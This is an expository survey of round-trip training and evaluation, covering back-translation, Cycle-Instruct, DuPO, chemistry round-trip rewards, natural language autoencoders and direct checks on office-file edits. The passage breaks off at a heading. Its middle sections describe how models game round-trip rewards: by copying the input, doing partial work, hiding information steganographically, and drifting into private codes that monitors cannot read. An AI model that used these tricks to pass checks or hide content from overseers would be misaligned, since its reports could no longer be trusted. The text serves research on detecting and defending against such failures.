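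As a translation system improves in one direction, it can write better training examples for the opposite direction. *Multilingual Bidirectional Unsupervised Translation through Multilingual Finetuning and Back-Translation* (2023) reports that each round of this training improved translation in both directions for seven languages with little translated text. The final model scored 22.9 BLEU from English to Kazakh, compared with an earlier best of 10.4, though it had also learned from human translations in other languages.

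In 2023, groups led by Li and Köksal adapted the idea to AI assistants, treating requests and answers as two languages. Instruction back-translation starts with a small set of requests and their answers. A model learns from this set to guess the request from the answer, then writes a request for each of many ordinary documents. An article about pruning roses might get the request "How should I prune my roses?" The assistant then learns to produce the article in response to that request.

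### Doing without the seed set

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle-Instruct*, start from raw text alone. Their method treats every paragraph with a question mark as a question and every other paragraph as an answer. A language model tidies each one so that it makes sense by itself. Two copies of a model then teach each other:

1. The answering model writes an answer to each real question.
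2. The question-writing model learns to recover the real question from that answer.
3. The question-writing model writes a question for each real answer.
4. The answering model learns to produce the real answer from that question.

The cycle then repeats, and both models keep learning. The targets in steps 2 and 4 are always real text, so neither model is trained to imitate the other's writing. But at the end, the researchers train a fresh model on all the pairs combined, and some of its targets are synthetic because they were written by the answering model.

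The table shows average scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. For these three datasets, Shen and colleagues took existing question-answer pairs and hid either the question or the answer in each pair.

| Training | Alpaca–GPT4 | Dolly | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 47.1 | 58.9 |
| Back-translation with a seed set (best of six versions) | 50.8 | 48.0 | 63.2 |
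| Cycle-Instruct | 53.2 | 51.1 | 63.0 |
| Cycle-Instruct, filtered | 54.2 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| All the real pairs | 55.0 | 53.5 | 62.6 |

These tests are independent, and on the two general datasets the method recovered most of the benefit of having real pairs. The medical scores are so close that their order probably means little. The quality of the text also helped, because GPT-4 wrote the answers in Alpaca–GPT4 and the smaller model was learning from a much stronger one, even though it never saw which answer went with which question. But Shen and colleagues also report that on dialogue logs and wikiHow articles, the filtered version beat a model trained on labels from GPT-4o Mini.

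### Keeping only the examples that survive

Round-trip agreement can be used to filter training data, as Alberti and colleagues did in 2019 with synthetic questions for training question-answering systems. One model writes a question about a passage to fit a chosen answer. A second model answers the question from the passage, and the question-answer pair stays in the training set only if the two answers match. This removes questions that the passage doesn't answer or that have several answers, but not questions that both models misread in the same way.

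With the made-up pass rates used earlier, filtering would raise the share of correct examples from 80% to 92% and discard 22 of every 100. That is worthwhile if synthetic examples are easy to produce. However, the remaining errors are the ones the round trip can't catch, and training on them could teach the model to make them more often.

The filter in *Cycle-Instruct* is much milder. It reconstructs each real question or answer from its synthetic partner, measures the distance between the embeddings of the reconstruction and the real text, and drops the worst 5%. This changed the averages by +0.9, −0.1 and +0.6 points, as the table shows. The effect is small, but the filter also removed little data.

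### Rewarding the round trip in translation

In 2016, He, Xia and colleagues proposed rewarding agreement directly, a method they called *dual learning*. One model translates a sentence into another language, a second model translates it back, and both learn from how well the original is recovered. This part of the training doesn't require sentences paired with their translations.

Recent versions mostly use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several outputs for the same input, and each output gets a reward. Training then makes an output more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

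advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four translations of a sentence earn rewards of 60, 50, 50 and 40. Their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the return model is bad at this sentence and all four rewards fall by 20, the advantages stay the same. Training therefore tolerates a weak return model better than a check on a single translation does, because the rewards only have to rank better outputs above worse ones. *SUDER* (2025), which applies round-trip rewards to models that handle both images and text, also describes a simpler option, which is to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring output in the group over the lowest-scoring one.

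Attia and Fikri trained the translation models described above with GRPO. The model produces four translations of an English sentence and then translates each one back into English. The reward is the chrF++ score between the original sentence and the back-translation. Both steps use the same weights, so the model that translates back into English also changes during training.

The average score against human translations rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the smaller model and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the larger. Scores improved in all six languages with both models. The gains are about the same as those from back-translated text, which is impressive because training on round-trip agreement needs only English sentences, while back-translation needs sentences in languages such as Aymara or Wolof.

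To check that the translations hadn't turned into nonsense that still translated back well, they used a separate model of the language to measure how probable each one was. The probability rose in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Bhojpuri. Many translations were still poor. For example, one sentence mentioned keeping dog treats on hand. The untrained model's Friulian translation came back as keeping "the houses handy", and the trained model's came back as having the dogs' bells in hand.

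They also conclude that translation into English improved, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had the model translate its own Aymara output back into English and compared the result with the original, so better translations into Aymara could explain the whole improvement. Translating human-written Aymara into English would have tested that direction separately.

The choice of similarity measure made a big difference. In tests on a few combinations of language and model, rewarding chrF++ raised scores against human translations by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.6 for BLEU. Rewarding BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings, raised the BLEURT score of the returned English while the quality of the Aymara translations collapsed, so the round-trip score alone would have made the training look successful.

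### Rewarding the round trip in chemistry

Chemistry has pairs of opposite tasks. *Reaction prediction* means predicting what a set of chemicals will produce, and *retrosynthesis* means finding which chemicals would produce a given substance. Another pair is describing a molecule in words and finding the molecule that fits a description. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on these tasks. The models write molecules as strings of characters, such as CCO for ethanol.

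The reward doesn't compare two strings. A frozen copy of the original model reads the output, y, and calculates how probable it finds the original input, x:

reward = log p(x | y) / L + α × F(y)

L is the length of the input, which stops long inputs from dominating. The first term is the same kind of score as in the information-theory bound. It takes little compute because the frozen model only has to score x, not generate a reconstruction. RTMol, a similar method from 2025 that does generate reconstructions, took more than 9 hours to train on the same model and data, compared with under 6 for the likelihood reward, and did better on only one measure.

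F(y) is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. Since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, Kong and colleagues find the lowest value that the first term takes in some trial steps and set α to cancel it. If the lowest value is −5, α is 5. Any output in the right format then gets at least 0, and any other output gets at most 0. (This could fail if a later output scored below −5.)

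The format term matters most in retrosynthesis. The input and output are both molecules, so the model can simply copy the molecule it was asked to break down, and the return model will easily recover it. To prevent this, chemistry software checks that the output consists of several distinct, valid chemicals. With the format term, 32.3% of answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 15.7% without it. The model that scored 32.3% appears to have also been trained on labelled reactions, and to have scored 31.1% before the round-trip reward was used. If both runs started from that model, copying cut its accuracy by about half. On the other two tasks tested, the format term changed accuracy by less than half a point.

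This check is crude, since a model could presumably copy the substance and add a molecule of water. But it shows that a simple rule about the output can prevent the most obvious way to cheat.

Here are the results on held-out test questions when training used no labelled examples. The figures are percentages of exact matches with the reference.

| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
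| Molecule from description | LlaSMol | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| | ChemDFM | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| Reaction prediction | LlaSMol | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| | ChemDFM | 55.9 | 60.1 |
| Retrosynthesis | ChemDFM | 17.1 | 15.1 |

Most of these gains are real but small, though for LlaSMol on retrosynthesis the paper reports a small gain in one place and a small loss in another. Agreement grew much more than accuracy. When ChemDFM predicted the product of a reaction and then worked back to the starting chemicals, it recovered them 54.7% of the time before training and 82.1% after, a rise of 27 points. Its accuracy at reaction prediction rose by only 4 points. The two figures come from different sets of reactions, but the gap is too wide for the round-trip score to be a good estimate of progress.

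One example suggests why retrosynthesis got worse. The reference answer was a single chemical, an ester. The trained model gave the ester plus sodium hydroxide, which would convert the ester into the desired product. Adding the hydroxide is chemically sensible and makes the product easier to predict, but the answer no longer matches the reference exactly. Measures of partial similarity improved, so the fall in exact matches may overstate the harm.

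The largest gain was in describing molecules, where ChemDFM's BLEU score rose from 28.6 to 44.7. Before this training, the model often wrote vague descriptions such as "The molecule is a triglyceride", which fits a huge number of molecules. The reward favours details that narrow down which molecule is being described. After one round of an extended version of the training, the model correctly named the acid in this triglyceride, but it also linked the molecule to a species of bacterium that the reference doesn't mention. After the next round, it no longer mentioned the bacterium.

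That extended version swaps the roles of the two steps after each round, so the improved model becomes the new frozen judge. Performance kept rising in both directions over four rounds, but by less each time.

### Making, filtering and rewarding on the same tasks

Kong and colleagues trained ChemDFM in several other ways without labelled pairs, which gives the most direct comparison of the different uses of a round trip. As a control, they rewarded the model only for being confident in its output, with no return step.

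| Training | Molecules from descriptions, exact matches (%) | Descriptions of molecules, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| Real inputs with synthetic outputs | 49.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples filtered by round trip | 53.3 | 38.9 |
| Synthetic inputs with real outputs | 54.8 | 37.9 |
| Reward for confidence | 54.9 | 39.0 |
| Reward for the round trip | 55.3 | 44.7 |

The results for molecules fit the argument for real outputs. Training on synthetic molecules lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but training on real molecules with synthetic descriptions did not lower it. The filtered examples were better than unfiltered synthetic outputs, but the model would still have done better with no extra training.

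The round-trip reward performed best on both tasks, but the reward for confidence produced about two thirds of the gain in descriptions (10.4 of 16.1 points). Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model commit to answers it already tended to give, which doesn't require a round trip.

The round-trip reward helped even when the researchers had reference descriptions. A reward based only on similarity to the references raised BLEU from 38.5 to 41.8, and adding the round-trip reward raised it to 49.2.

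### Hiding one number

Many tasks lose too much information for a full round trip. If a box holds 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, the total is 8, but nobody could reconstruct the question from the 8 alone. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hiding only one part of the input. In the return step, a model is given the 3 red balls and the total of 8, and has to work out how many balls are blue. If it gets 5, the original answer gets the reward.

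In general, the method divides the input x into a known part, k, and a hidden part, u. The model being trained does both steps. In the forward step, it produces y from k and u. In the return step, it tries to recover u from y and k. For mathematics, the reward depends on whether the model recovers the hidden number exactly, so no similarity measure is needed.

A program creates the return questions by replacing a number in a problem with a variable. Some of these questions are useless, for example because the number has no effect on the answer. To filter these out, She and colleagues sample several answers to the original problem and try the return question with each. They keep the question only if exactly one answer leads back to the hidden number. In a geometry problem whose correct answer is 468, the return step succeeded 69% of the time when given 468 and never when given 108 or 312.

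This filter doesn't use an answer key, so an answer that passes can still be wrong. Suppose a $100 price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. The correct result is $99, but a model may treat the changes as cancelling out and answer $100. If it makes the same mistake working backwards, it will recover the original $100 and earn the reward. The filter would also reject the correct answer, because the model would work backwards from $99 to a starting price of $99 instead of $100.

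Such errors can't have been very common, because a small Qwen model trained on the same problems with the correct answers as the reward did about as well as the same model trained with DuPO, at roughly 35% on independent tests. This is the best evidence that a round trip can sometimes replace an answer key.

DuPO also improved four models that were already good at mathematics. The averages below are for four sets of competition problems.

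| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1 | 84.4 |

The individual scores are noisier than they look. The paper describes each as an average over 32 attempts at every problem, but they all match whole numbers of correct answers on tests of 30 or 40 problems. For example, Qwen3-4B's improvement from 66.7% to 70.0% on one test is a gain of one problem. Across all four tests, each model gained seven to nine problems out of 130. No model did worse on any test, though, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be luck.

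DuPO produced larger gains when it filtered the return questions. In a separate comparison on three of the tests, it raised the 1.5B model's average by 7.3 points with the filter and 3.7 without it. For Qwen3-4B, the gains were 7.5 points with the filter and 2.1 without it.

For translation, DuPO uses ordinary back-translation. It raised the BLEU score of Seed-X, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, from 28.8 to 30.3 across 28 languages, and its COMET score from 87.0 to 89.1. These scores use human reference translations, so they are independent of the reward. DuPO also collected 7,000 translated sentences from another part of the same benchmark "to support our experiments", and some of the gain may come from those. Human experts rated the trained model about as highly as GPT-4o, but they didn't rate Seed-X before the training, so this doesn't show whether DuPO helped.

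### What the successful methods have in common

Freezing the return model does not seem essential. Kong and colleagues froze theirs to keep the reward stable, which also prevents the two steps from developing a shared code. But the return model kept learning in *Cycle-Instruct*, DuPO and the experiments by Attia and Fikri, and all three made gains on independent tests. None of these studies compared frozen and learning return models on the same task. The translation and chemistry runs were also short and penalized the model for moving too far from its starting point, so a learning return model may be riskier in longer training.

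It matters more that the model can already do both steps. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B got no exact matches on retrosynthesis before or after round-trip training, and its score on reaction prediction went from 0.5% to 0.3%. A round trip can help a model choose among answers it can already produce, but it can't add chemistry knowledge the model lacks.

The other common feature is a restriction that makes it harder for the model to reach agreement without doing the task. When the return step writes the training examples, using real text as the target provides that restriction. If agreement is used as a reward instead, the restriction has to come from elsewhere, such as the format check in retrosynthesis or the selection of return questions in DuPO. Even then, a team needs a small set of reference answers that it never trains on. Attia and Fikri noticed the collapse with BLEURT only because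 they had human translations in Aymara for comparison.

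## How can a model pass without doing the task?

A model told to translate, answer or edit can pass by ignoring the instruction and repeating its input, if the return step then copies the repeated input. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely in ordinary models but warn that it "can arise naturally" if developers train a model to raise its round-trip score.

Ordinary models mostly attempt the task they are given, because their training rewarded that. In the undo checks by Laban and colleagues, models skipped the edit in only about 3% of steps. Training on the round trip makes models less likely to attempt the task, since it reinforces any output that scores well, whether or not that output does the task. Someone who only uses the round trip to check a model's work, without training on it, will therefore rarely see most of the failures below. The main exceptions are half-finished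 work and guessing in the return step.

### Copying the input

A model could translate the manager's request into German and add the original English sentence in brackets at the end. The back-translation can then be copied from the English, giving a perfect score even if the German wrongly puts the deadline in March. An answer that restates its request could help FLIP's guess in the same way, so Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on bad answers with paraphrased requests inserted.

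Copying has occurred in real training runs. In retrosynthesis, it seems to have cut accuracy by about half until a format check stopped it. Kong and colleagues saw it mainly there, and they argue that copying is less likely when a task's input and output are different kinds of text. If a model is supposed to describe a molecule in words but repeats the molecule's string instead, the return model receives a string rather than a description and so assigns the original a lower probability. This explanation may be right, but their results don't establish it, because reaction prediction also goes from molecules to molecules and the format check made almost no difference there.

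The simplest defence against copying the input is a length limit. Allamanis and colleagues, for example, limited descriptions of code to 128 characters. This works when the output should be much shorter than the input. But a translation or an edited ledger has to be about as long as the original, so any limit that rules out a copy also rules out correct work.

Kong and colleagues suggest penalizing outputs that resemble the input. That would suit translation, where a long run of English words in a German sentence is nearly always a mistake. It would be a bad idea for editing, because a good edit leaves most of the document unchanged.

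### Doing an easier version of the task

A model can also do part of the task, or a simpler task that is easier to reverse. For example, it might change the deadline in the heading but not in the text, or translate an idiom word for word. Ordinary models do this without special training. Of the steps that Laban and colleagues sampled, a judge model classified 16.7% as partial attempts.

Training could make this worse, because the reward favours whatever the return model can reverse most reliably. Kong and colleagues discuss tasks in which many answers fit the same request. If a chemist asks for a molecule that dissolves in water, a model could answer "ethanol" every time. The return model would correctly infer that the request was for something soluble, and the first model would be rewarded, but a chemist looking for new compounds would learn nothing.

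The model may give too narrow a range of answers, although its answers in retrosynthesis still varied. The proposed remedy is to add a reward for variety, which software can calculate by comparing the molecules' structures. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, since it pushes the model towards answers it is less sure of.

### Hiding the original in the output

The best-known example of hidden information comes from CycleGAN, the method that turned images of horses into images of zebras. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed only solid grey there, yet the photograph restored from that map had all the dots in the right places.

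The network had stored the missing details in variations of brightness too faint for a person to notice. Increasing the contrast made them visible. To find out how much the return step relied on them, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the map. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is also too faint to see, damaged the restored photograph nearly as much as stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which affects larger patches of the map, did little harm. The return step apparently relied much more on the hidden signal than on the map a person would see.

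This happened because the round trip required restoring the original photograph from a map, which is impossible with an ordinary map. Maps leave out roof colours and the positions of trees, so a huge number of photographs fit the same map. The same pressure would probably arise if a team trained a model to write summaries and rewarded it for how well another model recovered the full text.

Both networks contributed to the trick. Chu and colleagues found that they could make the return network produce any photograph they chose by imperceptibly changing almost any map. The required change shrank as training went on, so the return network was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals.

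"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" proposes giving the map an extra channel, where the network could openly store the details the map leaves out. This has the same weakness as the bookkeeping files in the undo checks, because the return step could succeed however bad the map is.

Another defence is to remove the hidden signal. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a CycleGAN that converts between outlines of cell nuclei and microscope images. During training, a filter removes very fine detail from the generated images. With the filter, the images worked better as training data for a program that finds nuclei. But a filter like this may also remove genuine detail, and a network might learn to hide the signal in slightly coarser patterns instead.

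### Drifting away from English

Two language models can develop a private code by gradually changing what words mean. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured this with a chain of two translation models. One translated French captions into English, and the other translated that English into German. Training rewarded the pair only for good German. The English is like the output of a forward step, because it is rewarded only for what the next model can do with it, though the chain isn't a round trip because it never returns to French.

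The table shows BLEU scores against human translations. Some runs also rewarded English that a separate language model scored as probable, or English that matched the photograph the caption described.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second model only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with photographs | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
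| Both, with language model and photographs | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both models raised the German score by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. The first model also repeated the same token so much that the researchers had to cap the length of its English. Most of the improvement didn't require the first model to drift, since the German score still rose about three quarters as much when that model was frozen.

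The reward for probable English helped most, but it can't ensure that the English is about the right thing. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented message about two elephants and a lion. Models with no restrictions might express it as "floopy globber", and models rewarded only for fluency might use "democracy is a political system", which is perfect English but could serve equally well as a code for the message. Requiring the English to match the photograph is meant to prevent this.

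These rewards also improved the German, so keeping the English readable didn't hurt performance. The main difficulty is finding the extra data, because most texts don't come with a photograph of what they describe.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lists several kinds of drift that earlier researchers had seen. The grammar can degrade, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?", or a phrase can change its meaning, as when "an old teaching" came to mean "an old man". Changes of meaning are more dangerous for a round-trip check because a reader may not notice anything odd.

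Their remedy doesn't need photographs. They copy the pair of models and briefly train the copy on the task. The copied sender then writes example messages, and the original sender learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The receiver adapts to the new messages, and the process repeats. Regular patterns are easier to learn in a short time than odd conventions, so more of the original language is preserved. On the same kind of French-to-German game, this method reduced drift and produced better translations than the other methods they tried. It requires repeated rounds of training, and someone has to choose how long each round lasts.

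### When the message carries no information

Training can also fail because the forward step stops conveying any information. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) studied a game with two small networks, a speaker and an executor. The speaker receives a few examples of a rule for changing a grid of coloured squares, such as "rotate it, then add a border". It sends eight symbols, chosen from 32 with no preset meaning. The executor receives only those symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule.

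The networks were trained on rules built from 30 operations, used alone or in sequences of two or three. The main test used three-step rules that differed from every training rule, even after rotations and colour changes. When the speaker learned only from the executor's success and was trained on all the training rules from the start, the pair solved 2.3% of the new rules. The speaker had learned to send nearly the same message for every rule.

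If the speaker always sends the same message, the executor learns to ignore it, and then the speaker gains nothing by changing it. Unlike the other degenerate solutions, this one scores badly, but it is hard to escape through further training.

Starting with single operations and adding longer rules later raised the success rate to 15.8%. In that first stage, sending the same message every time is clearly worse than distinguishing between the rules, so the speaker never falls into the trap. The alternative was to keep the original mixture and reward the speaker directly for sending informative messages. For each position in the message, the extra reward is proportional to

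H(average distribution) − average H(individual distributions)

where H is entropy and each individual distribution gives the probabilities of the symbols in one episode. Suppose a speaker always sends symbol 7. Both terms are zero, so it gets no extra reward. If it picks 7 or 12 at random whatever it sees, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is still zero. But if it sends 7 for rotations and 12 for equally common reflections, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so it gets the reward for 1 bit.

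The extra reward raised the success rate to 15.0%, about the same as the staged training. In principle, a speaker could earn that reward without describing the rule, by sending 7 for small grids and 12 for large ones. More varied messages are not enough on their own, since another change to the reward doubled the number of different messages the speaker used for single operations, but the pair solved only 1.9% of the new rules.

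The speaker's messages also collapsed in a small pilot with two copies of a Qwen language model, and the extra reward usually prevented the collapse. But a second library of rules never caused one, and Capone found no way to predict which libraries would. Collapse is worth checking for in any training run of this kind, since counting how often a message identifies its rule takes little effort.

The return step can also succeed without a useful message. The forward lift measures this by replacing the message with a placeholder. Capone used a variation in which the executor received a message meant for another rule. On unfamiliar two-step rules, the share of correct squares fell from 81% to 36%, and almost no grids were completely right. A lenient similarity measure would still have given credit for the correct squares.

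Both tests roughly double the number of return steps. They also miss a return step that corrects mistakes, such as the 200 kg of butter in the recipe. That step still needs the rest of the translation, so the forward lift would be high.

### Describing what happens inside a model

In 2026, Anthropic built a method for reading a language model's internal state that relies entirely on a round trip. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, at every token. The method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Together, the two models form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

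The reconstruction score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, so the measure has something like a placeholder baseline built in. Scores for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The round-trip score depends only on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, so a model could in principle score well even if its English description is false or meaningless. The score is still tempting as a test of whether the description is true, because nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare it with.

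#### Hidden codes and copied text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected two degenerate solutions. The models might develop a private code, or the description might just repeat the text the original model was reading.

The models developed codes in early experiments. Some descriptions turned into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) continued to rise. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary English summaries written by Claude. During the main training, they penalized the describing model for moving too far from that style.

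They then tested the finished NLAs by shuffling the descriptions' paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French before reconstruction. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. The FVE would have fallen much more if the descriptions had used a code that depended on exact words. The researchers still think that enough further training would probably produce such a code.

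A length limit also restricted copying. The descriptions sometimes quoted sentences from the original text, but each description had to be under 500 tokens, and the texts were longer.

#### False descriptions that reconstruct well

The descriptions contained many false statements, at about the same rate throughout training. For example, one NLA description falsely stated that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were more reliable. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up experiment, found that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for names and other entities and 24% for details.

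Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect some false descriptions to pass a round-trip check, because a description can identify an activation without being true of it. At a party, "the banker by the window" may be enough to find the right person even if he is a dentist. Similarly, the reconstructing model only has to find the right activation.

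In the follow-up experiment, researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The second NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the ordinary one's 0.70, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. As the ordinary NLA trained on reconstruction, the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6%.

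At least two things could explain why such false text works so well. The descriptions usually end by correctly quoting the last word of the passage, and this may provide most of the useful information. An NLA trained to write only the final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the original text in a regular way that the reconstructing model can learn, which would make them a kind of code. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

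Training does remove text that serves no purpose. In another test, every starting summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help with reconstruction, and it took up some of the limited number of tokens. False statements that differ from one activation to another can help with reconstruction, so they may stay.

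These experiments used a small, older model and less data than Anthropic did, so the share of false statements is probably higher than in the best NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction slightly more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which claims were true.

#### Can a reader tell which description is true?

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, uses the relabelling argument to prove that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. Denamganaï then measures what readers do learn by giving a monitor an NLA description and asking it to pick the true account of a real conversation from several short accounts. The false accounts closely resemble the true one but contain one or two false claims.

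Sometimes the monitor can easily pick out a true account without help, so the study subtracts a baseline score, measured by giving the monitor the description of a different conversation. If the baseline is 40% and the real description raises the score to 55%, the gain is 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions were useful for identifying which conversation they came from, with gains of 58% to 74%. They were much less useful for distinguishing a true account from similar alternatives. A language model that read the descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Google's Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

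A private code between the two models doesn't seem to explain this. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructing model with one from a different NLA, which had never seen the original NLA's descriptions. For Qwen, the replacement did no worse. For Gemma, the original partner did better with the descriptions in some tests, which suggests that the pair had developed some private conventions. But even the original partner was poor at separating true accounts from false ones.

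A reader can check these accounts against the conversation, so it's more important to test cases where the conversation doesn't contain the answer. Denamganaï had models answer multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then tested whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

NLAs can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method, which seems right given the error rates.

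### Which defences are worth the cost?

Simple precautions are probably enough for evaluating an ordinary model. A program can flag outputs that copy the input, a placeholder test shows how much of the input can be guessed in the return step, and reading a sample of outputs will reveal half-finished work. Hidden signals and private codes are unlikely unless someone has trained the model on a round trip.

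Training requires more than freezing the return model. Freezing prevents the two steps from developing a shared code, but it doesn't remove the return model's existing weaknesses. Chu and colleagues made their return network produce any photograph they liked by changing only the map it was given. Freezing also prevents the return model from improving.

Another option is to keep a separate return model out of training and use it only for testing. If the score falls sharply with the new model, the original pair may have developed a code, or the new model may just be worse at the task, so the test works best with a model of similar ability. A new model can learn an unfamiliar code if it is trained on messages that use it. In Capone's game, a fresh executor solved 11% to 12% of the new rules after training on the speaker's messages, which is good evidence that the messages contained information,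 though a person still couldn't read them.

Paraphrasing the output before the return step is a more direct way to break codes that depend on particular words. It requires an extra model call, and the paraphrasing model may drop details or correct mistakes that the check was supposed to find. This would be easier for molecules, because the same molecule can be written as many strings, and software could switch to another string without changing the chemistry. Paraphrasing doesn't remove false claims in plain English, because a good paraphrase keeps them.

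The remaining option is to test the output itself. The fluency check that Attia and Fikri ran on their translations is a sensible way to detect garbled text, but "democracy is a political system" would pass it whether or not the model had done the task. Their comparison with human translations is much stronger evidence.

If such a test is added to the reward, the model can learn to satisfy the test as well. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward verifiably true claims in NLA descriptions and penalize verifiably false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false.

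Adding the judge only for the last 50 training steps worked better. The claims in the descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the descriptions did worse on only one of the other tests, which measured whether they mentioned a concept the researchers had planted in the activations. However, the judge could check only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was doing with that text.

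Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training on reconstruction isn't always better. All their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model might have solved a mathematics problem.

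## Which direct checks catch what a round trip misses?

A direct check is done on the edited file before anyone reverses the edit. It confirms that the requested change is there and that everything else is unchanged. A program can confirm both if someone has specified what should and shouldn't change.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) introduces OfficeEditBench, a benchmark of this kind with 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved figure is 20,075,477. The model has to correct the workbook, a chart in the meeting slides and the related conclusions, while leaving the source records and the figures for other states and months unchanged. Correcting only the workbook is *under-editing*, and rewriting the source records as well is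 *over-editing*.

An undo check is much better at catching over-editing than skipped edits. If the model rewrote source records, they will probably still be wrong after the undo, but slides it never touched will match the original even if it was supposed to change them.

A task in OfficeEditBench passes only if every required change is present and every protected item, including text, formulas, notes and table structure, matches the starting file. Wu and Wu tested their checking programs on files that they already knew should pass or fail. On the 50 easy tasks, the programs accepted every correct file and rejected every file that was unchanged or had an unrelated change alongside the right edit. On the 50 hard tasks, unchanged files scored 0 for the requested changes and 100 for preservation, whereas an undo check would probably have given them full marks.

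### Three assistants, 170 tasks

The table shows how many tasks three commercial assistants passed.

| Tier | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50 tasks) | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium (70 tasks) | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard (50 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistants didn't all have the same number of attempts, so small differences between them mean little. The zeros are partly due to strict grading. A hard task has roughly 40 checks, and an assistant with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass the whole task only 13% of the time. But all three averaged less than 45 out of 100 on the requested changes alone, so they were far from passing.

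An undo check could miss some of WorkBuddy's failures. In one task, WorkBuddy changed the definition of a late flight to a delay of 15 minutes or more, but left a flight with a 15-minute delay labelled as on time. Reversing the new definition would restore the original document, so the check would not catch the error. In another task, WorkBuddy apparently replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The number was right, but it would no longer update when the data changed. An undo check that compared only the displayed numbers would miss this too.

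Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. The worksheet would still be visible after the undo step, so a sufficiently thorough comparison with the original would find the error, though many users wouldn't care about it.

WorkBuddy failed 33 of the medium tasks. In 11 of those, it passed every preservation check and failed only on the requested changes. An undo check is most likely to miss failures like these.

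Direct checks also make mistakes. One program rejected a chart because its value was more precise than the rounded reference, a difference of 23 megawatt-hours in 20 million. Wu and Wu haven't had people grade the files independently, so it's unclear how many of the rejected files a user would have accepted.

### Checking what Word sees

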